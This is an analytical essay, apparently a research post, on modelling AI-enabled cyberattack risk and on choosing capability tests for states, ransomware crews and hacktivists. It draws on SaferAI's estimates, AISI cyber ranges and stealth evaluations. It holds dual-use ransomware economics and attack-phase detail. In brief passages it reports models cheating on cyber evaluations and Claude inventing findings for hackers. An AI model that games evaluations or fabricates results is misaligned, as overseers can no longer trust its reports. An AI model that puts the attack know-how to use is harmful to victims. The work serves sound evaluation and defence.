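| OC5 | Espionage, using malware that keeps rewriting itself | A large defence contractor | Falls |

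SaferAI defines risk as the expected damage per year from all attackers of one kind:

risk = *A* × *N* × *P* × *D*,

where *A* is the number of attackers, *N* the attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage in dollars when it does. The chance of success is itself a product,

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

with one term for each ATT&CK tactic the attacker can't do without. Each *p* is the chance of achieving that tactic given success at the one before.

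An expert who forgets that condition will make long attacks look much harder than they are. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance at each step against half of the victims and a 30% chance against the other half. The attacker completes all five steps against 30% of victims, because anyone who gets past the first step is probably in a weakly defended network. Using the average chance of 60% for every step gives only 8%.

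In some scenarios, the team assumed that reconnaissance, resource development or defense evasion always succeeds. An attacker who failed at the first two would never start the attack, and skill at evasion already affects the chances of success at the other steps. This assumption avoids double counting, but it makes it impossible to isolate what a spy would gain from better stealth. The models also have no direct way to represent the fixed cost of a mass-exploitation campaign, so a cheaper exploit can only appear as more attackers, more attempts or better results at a later step.

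### Ransomware against a small business

SaferAI's worked example is a crew of about ten people with about $1 million, working as affiliates of a ransomware operator. They break in through known flaws in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees. The table gives the crew's chances of success without AI, and the limits on AI's help that the study's estimators mentioned most often.

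| Step | Chance without AI | Most the total could grow if this step never failed | What limits AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | 60% | 1.7 times | Defences, and AI errors that people have to correct |
| Execution | 50% | 2 times | The victim's particular systems and security tools |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 1.4 times | Well-restricted accounts, prompt patching |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 1.5 times | Networks divided into isolated parts |
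| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 1.25 times | Offline backups, a quick response |
| Getting paid | About 30% | 3.3 times | The victim's finances, insurance and policy |

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives an 11% chance that an attempt ends in encryption, and including the chance of payment lowers this to 3.3%. The experts didn't re-estimate steps with a baseline of 85% or more, and including any such steps would lower both figures slightly. In an invented example, 100 crews making 50 attempts each per year would encrypt about 546 networks and collect about 164 ransoms. At the $100,000 SaferAI assumes for a typical ransom, those ransoms would total about $16 million. The model also counts the victims' recovery costs as damage.

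The $100,000 figure is plausible for the period when LockBit was strongest. Its affiliates collected $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States, or roughly $53,500 per attack. If 30% of the victims paid, the average payment was about $178,000. SaferAI puts the average LockBit payout far lower in later years, at about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025.

The 11% chance of reaching encryption is much lower than the 60% used earlier in the affiliate's budget. That budget used a survey of attacks that victims had noticed, whereas SaferAI counts every attempt, including those that never get in. Buying access would remove the first step and raise the chance to 18%. The crew could then expect about $5,460 in ransom per victim before the operator's cut, less than the $6,400 average asking price for access on the RAMP forum. Either crews pay much less for access to small firms, or the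 model's success rates are too low for crews that buy access.

Payment has the most room for improvement of any step, and is among the steps the human experts disagreed about most. Some thought AI would find more damaging files to threaten victims with, and would help criminals who write poor English. Others said that company policy determines whether a victim pays, or that professional negotiators would outdo an AI model. They also doubted that an AI's hacking skill still predicts its writing skill, since developers now train models so heavily on technical tasks.

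The experts also questioned whether better technical help would create many new crews. An operator has to accept each affiliate, and LockBit asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Newcomers could instead use old, freely available ransomware code, but victims might not take an unknown name seriously.

### Cybench and BountyBench

To estimate AI's effect, SaferAI asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. It considered 24 sets of tests and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model mark the answers. It chose two:

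- Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges in cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation. The time the fastest human team needed for a challenge serves as a measure of its difficulty.
- BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report them. The AI model has to detect, exploit or patch each flaw.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the main skill in phishing, which is the scenario where AI raised risk most. The ransom estimates have a similar problem, because experts had to judge how much more a crew could demand if its AI could solve harder Cybench puzzles. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a UC Berkeley report, lists a benchmark that does cover automated social engineering, Meta's CyberSecEval 3. SaferAI considered that benchmark but didn't use it.

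SaferAI also had to improvise a way to turn a benchmark score into a single difficulty level. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the o3 model, had solved five BountyBench tasks. SaferAI ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, with help from AI models. The five solved tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. SaferAI then added up the ranks from the easiest task and stopped at task 14, where the sum was 105, because the next rank would have pushed it over 113. The simulated attackers therefore had an AI that could solve tasks 1 to 14, although Codex CLI had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

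Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 challenges Anthropic ran in 2025. On BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% and Codex CLI with o3 solved 12.5%. SaferAI thought the o3 score understated what the best AI of late 2025 could do, because the public leaderboard had no results for newer models.

The late-2025 setting is now out of date. SaferAI also modelled attackers with an AI that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI used from both benchmarks, and found significantly higher risk than in the late-2025 setting. This second setting is probably the better guide for models like Claude Mythos Preview.

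A commenter on SaferAI's later post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about Mythos Preview's likely impact. SaferAI replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation, and that it was working to add cyber ranges, transcripts of what models do, and records of real incidents.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. One scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so they covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses.

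For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The team tested this method on the scenario the humans had covered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when a model multiplies its factors. If the simulated figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% lower, the total is 91% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

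The simulated results may therefore understate the risk, but the human estimates are not a reliable standard for comparison either. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

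### What the AI of late 2025 changed

Modelled risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In the phishing scenario, the simulated experts said AI could already personalise emails and collect information about recipients. None of the four factors explained most of the change across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought police attention and a shortage of infrastructure would limit attackers.

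The two declines are hard to take at face value. SaferAI suspects that they come partly from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the model calculates an average as

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose that without AI a ransom is most likely to be $1 million but could be anything from nothing to $10 million. The average is then $2.33 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely ransom to $1.1 million, but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.4 million, the average falls to $1.1 million. The expert expects higher ransoms, and the model shows a drop of 53%.

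For large companies, the modelled chance of a successful ransomware attack rose, and the simulated experts' doubts were about the size of the ransom. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow elite spies down and sometimes mislead them. Claude did mislead the hackers Anthropic calls GTG-1002 by inventing findings. But spies can stop using a tool that doesn't help them, so it is hard to see why having access to one would make them less dangerous.

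Successful ransomware attacks rose sharply against small firms and only modestly against large ones. This fits the earlier argument that a lower cost per victim exposes smaller organisations. The results for electricity utilities were less clear, because AI drew relatively more attackers to the large utility, but successful attacks on it grew less than those on the small one.

SaferAI's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics that gained most from AI. Its detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation, and in some scenarios the chance of initial access fell. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that in human experts' estimates for small-business ransomware, privilege escalation accounted for most of the gain in success from late-2025 AI, and lateral movement for little. With the more capable AI, the gains were spread more evenly. A test designer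 who relied on the summary might therefore leave out privilege escalation, the skill that mattered most in the one scenario with human estimates.

The post also ranks tactics by how often attackers fail at them, which is a different kind of bottleneck from the expensive phases in Google DeepMind's cost survey. In this ranking, privilege escalation was harder than lateral movement without AI, but easier with late-2025 AI. However, the study's baseline chances of success, 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, suggest that lateral movement was already harder without AI. The difference may arise because the post used full ranges rather than single values. If so, the ranking is not reliable enough to decide which skill to test first.

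### Is it better to ask about the total?

A commenter on SaferAI's post thought experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. Multiplying separate estimates leaves out how attackers and defenders react, which could change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more. SaferAI's models assume fixed defences and treat the factors as independent. The team hasn't yet compared its results with real incidents.

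SaferAI answered that narrow questions are easier to reason about and ensure that all the experts have the same scenario in mind. It conceded that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, and it hopes to use both methods in future. The commenter may well be right when the goal is to predict total damage, but someone choosing tests needs to know which steps the damage depends on, and a single total doesn't show this.

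GovAI, a research organisation, starts from one capability instead of a whole benchmark. In 2025 it surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. It asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop exploits as good as those of elite groups. GovAI concluded that worms that damage data could plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled if the capability was widely available.

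GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. Still, the result points directly to a test developers can run, which is whether a model lets a moderately skilled person write an elite exploit. SaferAI's risk models need an extra step, in which an expert uses a puzzle score to make a guess about a tactic.

### How much depends on the attacker

SaferAI found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Its scenarios aren't well suited to detecting one, because most differ in attacker, victim and method, as amateur phishing and espionage by a leading state do. The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the victim, as do the two utility scenarios. To measure the attacker's effect, SaferAI would need a pair in which an extortionist and a spy break into the same company in the same way.

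Every scenario also uses scores from the same two benchmarks. If a new AI model were much better at negotiating ransoms or reading stolen mail but no better at the benchmark tasks, the modelled risk would stay the same for every attacker. The risk models can therefore help identify where another test would be useful, such as for the payment step in ransomware, but they can't show that tests chosen for a particular attacker predict harm better than a general set would.

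Some attackers also do only part of an attack. In the initial access broker scenario, most of the harm comes after the broker has sold the passwords, so SaferAI had to make rough assumptions about what the buyers would do. SaferAI suggests linking this model to the ransomware model in future.

An attacker's motives can matter more than any skill a test could measure. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines attacks that would cause $100 billion in damage. Leading states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to hold them back outside wartime, so it is unclear how making such attacks easier for them would affect risk. An AI that gave less skilled attackers the same ability would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks, which appear easier, are a more useful basis for deciding when developers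 should add safeguards.

None of the scenarios in SaferAI's study has an attacker seeking publicity. The DDoS attackers are a criminal syndicate, and hacktivism is mentioned only in passing, as a possible motive for stealing data from small government agencies. Adding a hacktivist scenario would require another measure of harm, because SaferAI counts damage in dollars, and a ten-minute outage of a town council's website costs almost nothing even if many people hear about it.

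## Choosing which AI skills to test for each attacker

SaferAI used scores from the same two benchmarks to model nine very different operations, from amateur phishing to elite espionage. An assessor can instead start with the costs of one kind of operation and choose tests that fit that operation.

### From a cost profile to a list of tests

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the operation. "Reading a foreign ministry's mail for three years" is specific enough to cost, while "a state actor" is not.
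2. Divide the operation's cost among the seven headings, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Match each heading with a test that resembles the work attackers do under it.
4. Measure what fraction of that work's cost the AI model removes.
5. Multiply each fraction by its heading's share and add up the results.
6. Change the shares within a plausible range and see whether the conclusion holds.

If *w*(*a*,*p*) is the share of attacker *a*'s cost that falls under heading *p*, and *r*(*p*) is the fraction of that cost the model removes, then

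saving for attacker *a* = Σ *w*(*a*,*p*)·*r*(*p*),

summed over the seven headings.

Each phase's share of an attacker's budget limits how much a test of that phase could change the estimate of the attacker's total saving, so the shares can help decide what to test first. Suppose a model might cut the cost of staying hidden by anywhere from 0 to 80%. If staying hidden takes 25% of a spy's budget, a stealth test could change the estimate of the spy's total saving by up to 20 percentage points. For an extortionist who spends 5% on it, the same test could change the estimate by at most 4 points, so other tests should come first.

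The score that Rodriguez and colleagues propose also combines savings across phases, but they sort attacks by method, such as phishing, malware and denial of service. Their examples of phishing include both a 2024 ransomware attack on the mortgage company loanDepot and the 2016 leak of emails from the Democratic National Committee. A saving calculated for phishing would therefore mix a ransomware group's costs with those of a state intelligence service.

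### Turning a test score into a saving

A model's success rate on a test is usually higher than the share of cost it removes. Suppose a person can do a task at cost *h*. The model succeeds with probability *s*, each attempt costs *c* including the time to check it, and the person does the work whenever the model fails. The task then costs *c* + (1 − *s*)·*h* on average, so the fraction saved is

*r* = *s* − *c*/*h*.

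A model that succeeds 40% of the time, at a tenth of the person's cost per attempt, removes 30% of the cost.

Some failures also do damage. If each one causes a further loss *x*, the saving falls by (1 − *s*)·*x*/*h*. Take a model that succeeds 90% of the time at a tenth of the person's cost. An extortionist who can shrug off a failure saves 80%. A spy who loses ten times the cost of the task at each failure, because the victim discovers the intrusion, would end up paying 20% more than without the model. (This assumes that the person never fails, which flatters people.)

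The fraction *r* therefore depends on both the attacker and the heading. An assessor can allow for this by running each test under that attacker's conditions, including its wages and the consequences of getting caught.

### Two invented models

Every number in the next table is invented. The two AI models are equally good at choosing targets, preparing tools, gaining access and securing the payoff. Model A is much better at spreading through networks, and model B is much better at staying hidden and handling stolen data.

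| Cost heading | State's share | Ransomware crew's share | Hacktivists' share | Model A removes | Model B removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target selection | 10% | 5% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Tooling | 25% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Access | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Spreading inside the network | 10% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Staying hidden | 25% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Handling stolen data | 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
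| Payoff | 0% | 25% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total saving from model A** | **27%** | **37%** | **22.5%** | | |
| **Total saving from model B** | **45.5%** | **24.5%** | **25.5%** | | |

The state in this example spies but never extorts victims or publicises anything, so it spends nothing on the payoff phase. The hacktivists deface websites and occasionally leak documents, so they spend more on access than a group that only rents DDoS attacks.

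For the ransomware crew, model A's total is 0.05×0.2 + 0.10×0.3 + 0.20×0.4 + 0.30×0.7 + 0.05×0.1 + 0.05×0.2 + 0.25×0.1 = 0.37. More than half of it comes from spreading. Assessors should be more concerned about model A for ransomware and model B for espionage.

The ransomware result is fairly robust. If the crew spends 20% on spreading and 35% on the payoff, instead of 30% and 25%, model A still leads by 31% to 24.5%. Model B would overtake it only if spreading's share fell below about 9%, with the difference going to the payoff.

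Model A still saves more than the other model when the affiliate buys access. In the earlier affiliate's budget, access took 54% of the cost. With that share, and the other headings scaled down in proportion, model A saves 38% and the other model 31%. But the affiliate gets the saving on access only if brokers lower their prices. If brokers keep that saving, model A saves the affiliate about 17% and the other model about 9%.

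The hacktivist result is much weaker. Model B's three-point lead comes entirely from the 5% of its budget that the group spends on stolen data. A group that stole nothing and spent that money on publicity instead would save 22% with either model.

### What the sum leaves out

The hacktivists spend nothing on spreading through networks, so the formula gives no value to model A's skill at it, which is the model's best. But they may spend nothing on it because they don't know how to do it, in which case model A could give them a new capability. Cost shares don't measure that kind of uplift, so an assessor should test any skill the attacker lacks, however small its share of the cost, using participants of the attacker's ability.

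An attacker's cost profile also changes once it starts using AI. After adopting model A, the ransomware crew would spend 63% of what it used to on each attack. The share spent on spreading would fall from 30% to 14%, and the share spent on the payoff phase would rise from 25% to 36%, so the next model needs testing against the new profile. The crew might also use the savings for more attacks. Its old budget would pay for 59% more, if the crew could find enough victims and workers.

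The harm each attacker does has to be accounted for separately. Suppose that the danger from each attacker grows in proportion to its saving, and that ransomware operations do *k* times as much total harm as state operations. With hacktivists left out, model A scores 0.27 + 0.37*k* and model B scores 0.455 + 0.245*k*, so model A is more dangerous overall if *k* is above about 1.5. Tests of cyber skills can't measure *k*, and comparing a ministry's secrets with a hospital's downtime is partly a political judgement.

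### Networks with nobody on guard

Spreading is the skill with the most realistic public tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds cyber ranges that simulate company networks.

| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Results in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | A company network, attacked in 32 steps | No defenders or penalties for alerts | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 for a later version |
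| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial systems | The same | Mythos Preview: unsolved in April, 3 of 10 for a later version |
| Zero Energy | A research company with stronger security | Automated protection on each machine, nobody to respond | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It adds that the range had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI repeated both caveats in July 2026.

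Zero Energy, which AISI announced in December 2026, is harder. The team planted no route into the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools to take over the research department's Windows systems. The range ran automated protection, but no person or AI investigated what it found, and the article mentions no penalty for triggering alerts.

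The models also had an easier start than AISI intended, because a router error let them pose as machines inside the network and skip breaking in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the simulation will have separate tests for models starting outside and inside the network. That would give an assessor one result for gaining access and another for spreading.

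AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable for the skills tested, because a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But it doesn't mean the models would do as well against a company that actively defends itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

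A Zero Energy score is still very informative about ransomware attacks, because a ransomware crew needs to reach the important servers before anyone responds, and many victims respond slowly. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. The same score is much less informative about espionage that requires staying in a network for years.

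Whether an AI run is cheaper than human labor depends on the wages the attacker pays. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. If a model could complete the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones for that amount, it would cost far less than paying the standard expert in Google's survey to do it (about $5,000), but more than paying an i-Soon hacker ($125).

Another weakness of using ranges to measure savings by phase is that they don't show why a model stopped. A model that stops at step 22 may lack the skill for step 23, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that AISI's tests can't distinguish between the two. Testers could find out by starting the model at step 23 and checking whether it completes that step.

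Testers should also read the records of successful runs, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Attackers don't have to follow a test's rules, so they might use some of these tricks, but a shortcut that works only because of a flaw in the test would not help a real attacker.

### Can a model stay hidden?

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on fifty challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. This was an early example of a developer measuring stealth, since some challenges required the model to carry out an operation without setting off security software.

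| Skill | Success rate | Challenges solved, if each counts once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational security, including evading detection | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The percentages come from Rodriguez and colleagues. The last column shows the only way to divide the fifty challenges and eleven successes that gives those percentages, assuming each challenge belongs to one group. If those counts are right, solving one more reconnaissance challenge would have doubled the reconnaissance score, so the differences between skills are a rough guide at best.

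The model also did worse on harder challenges, solving six of the ten simplest but only one of the twelve hardest. It mistyped commands, relied on generic strategies and got stuck repeating small variations of a failed attempt. The scores are now out of date, but the team's complaint that evaluations neglected evasion and persistence still applies to AISI's ranges.

Outside testers examine stealth in newer models. Evasion is one of the three domains covered by the shorter tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular. An assessor worried about spies would need the evasion score on its own, because a combined score could hide weak evasion behind strong results in the other domains. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments before release, but its top threshold doesn't mention stealth.

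RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing against active defenders because capture-the-flag challenges may soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models. It also reports that one model built on another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. Ransomware affiliates often start from someone else's break-in too, so a test on a network that hasn't been breached could overstate their costs.

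Testers may not need to build their own detection systems. AISI has let models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own platform, which had the same detection systems as the live one. The exercise was meant to help defenders, but testers could use the same setup to measure stealth. They would count a run as successful only if the model reached its goal without triggering an alert that the security team chose to investigate. To simulate a spy who returns every few months, they would also have to stop the model, change some passwords and machines, and make it resume.

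### Which tests fit which attacker

Mass exploitation depends on finding flaws that nobody else has reported, and tests of this skill have improved. Irregular published the design of its FrontierCyber benchmark in June 2026. Models attack real phones, databases, online services and networks with their normal defences on, and Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), the benchmark also credits partial progress. For instance, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to learn that name, so if it appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions.

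Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working exploit for it. A result like this is direct evidence of a skill that groups such as Cl0p need.

For each of four threat models, the next table lists the skills to test first, the closest existing test, and the changes that would make that test fit the attacker better.

| Threat model | Skill | Closest existing test | What to add |
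| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Staying unnoticed | Evasion tasks from Rodriguez and colleagues and Irregular | Defenders who investigate, and long gaps between visits |
| State | Sorting stolen data | A few reconnaissance puzzles from Rodriguez and colleagues | Large collections in several languages, with known valuable items |
| State | Understanding industrial systems before sabotage | Cooling Tower | Penalties for alerts |
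| Ransomware | Spreading through a network | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | Backups to find, and a response team to outrun |
| Ransomware | Negotiating | None on the Frontier Model Forum's list | Victims with different budgets and reasons to pay |
| Mass exploitation | Finding unknown flaws | FrontierCyber | More business software, such as file-transfer products |
| Mass exploitation | Exploiting many servers reliably | BountyBench, in part | Many differently configured copies of each target |
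| Hacktivist | Choosing targets and getting noticed | None on the Frontier Model Forum's list | Editors who judge which claims they would report |
| Hacktivist | Using exposed industrial controls | Cooling Tower, in part | A start at the control panel, with a beginner in charge |

States and ransomware crews both need to move through unfamiliar networks, so testers can use one simulated network for both. They could run the test twice, ending the state's attempt as soon as defenders notice the intruder, but letting the ransomware crew continue and try to finish before defenders stop it.

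### The work that few tests cover

The Frontier Model Forum's list omits negotiation, publicity and the sorting of stolen data, though some tests partly cover sorting. The reconnaissance puzzles in Google's set included deciding which of several items mattered most, which is a related skill. But a puzzle with a few items can't measure how many valuable messages a model would miss among a million.

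The gap probably exists partly because sorting, negotiation and publicity are hard to mark automatically, while a captured flag is either right or wrong. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, built a test of 100 requests for help with attack techniques, and chose the techniques partly because a program could check the answers. Their test has 17 requests about collecting data but none about getting into a network or moving through it, which together take half of the ransomware crew's budget in the invented example.

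Researchers could test negotiation by having volunteers play a company's managers. Each volunteer would receive a budget, an insurance policy and an account of what the thieves had taken, and would keep any money they didn't pay. Researchers could then compare an AI model with a human negotiator. They would need to measure both the share of volunteers who paid and how much they paid. The experiment would probably exaggerate the model's influence, since the volunteers wouldn't have lawyers and police advising them to refuse.

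AISI has done some related work to build on. It has a framework for measuring how text-based models assist with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, and it has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people.

Publicity is harder to test because announcing invented attacks to the public would cause some of the harm the test is meant to measure. Testers could instead give a panel of journalists a mix of real and fabricated claims, some written by people and some by a model, and ask which they would report. This would measure whether journalists would report a claim, but not whether readers would care about it.

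### One general suite or several

The case for a general suite is strong because many attackers need the same skills and a developer doesn't know who will use its model. This uncertainty about users is greatest for open-weight models, which people can download and run privately. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027. A spy agency could then use them without any company seeing what it was doing.

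Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco, object to treating a high score on a general test suite as evidence of danger. A capability causes harm only if attackers adopt it, and they are more likely to do so if it cuts costs, works on many victims at once, needs little expertise or gets past defences. The harm then depends on who those attackers are, whether it lets them do anything new, and how many newcomers join them.

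Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's phishing count fell suddenly after March 2023, when a provider of free domain names shut down. They conclude that writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing, so studies of how well a model writes them may have measured the wrong thing. The inference is reasonable, but attack counts don't measure whether each attack became more effective, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models.

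They also point to research on fooling image-recognition systems with specially altered pictures. One 2013 paper has led to more than 7,700 others on the subject. Yet they know of no documented case in which criminals used the mathematical methods central to this research to harm a working system.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test shows how capability differs from risk. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to about 90% of the requests and answered about half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because a chatbot that answers technical questions speeds up familiar work but doesn't let a complete beginner carry out an attack. They warned that automating the work ransomware crews do inside a network would be more serious. Later in 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to automate much of that work against at least 17 organisations, so the moderate rating doesn't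 apply to current agents, though the method behind it still does.

The best reply to Lukošiūtė and Swanda is that nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will adopt, so broad testing works as an early warning. They accept that their framework is incomplete, but argue that limited resources force researchers to set priorities. The Zero Energy test range supports both arguments. It revealed research skills that AISI hadn't seen in earlier models, which a suite built around last year's attackers might have missed. But it took five months to build, and The Straits Times reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Few organisations could build a range like that for every kind of attacker.

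A general test suite also gives each skill a weight, even if nobody chose it. If the split of Google's fifty challenges is right, exploitation made up 32% of the total score, reconnaissance 18% and negotiation none. Equal weights aren't neutral either. If each of the seven headings made up one-seventh of an attacker's costs, the hypothetical model A would save the attacker 29% and model B 36%. Model B would look more dangerous, and someone protecting hospitals from ransomware would watch it instead of model A, which is the greater ransomware threat.

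It makes sense for most developers to use a common set of tests that scores each skill separately, plus a few tests built for particular attackers. The first tests added should cover stealth against real defenders and sorting stolen data, since these take 45% of the state's budget in the example and existing tests cover them poorly. Tests of whole operations are still necessary, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for scoring them.

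Publishing the separate scores would also let other people apply their own weights. A hospital and a foreign ministry could then draw different conclusions about a model from the same results.
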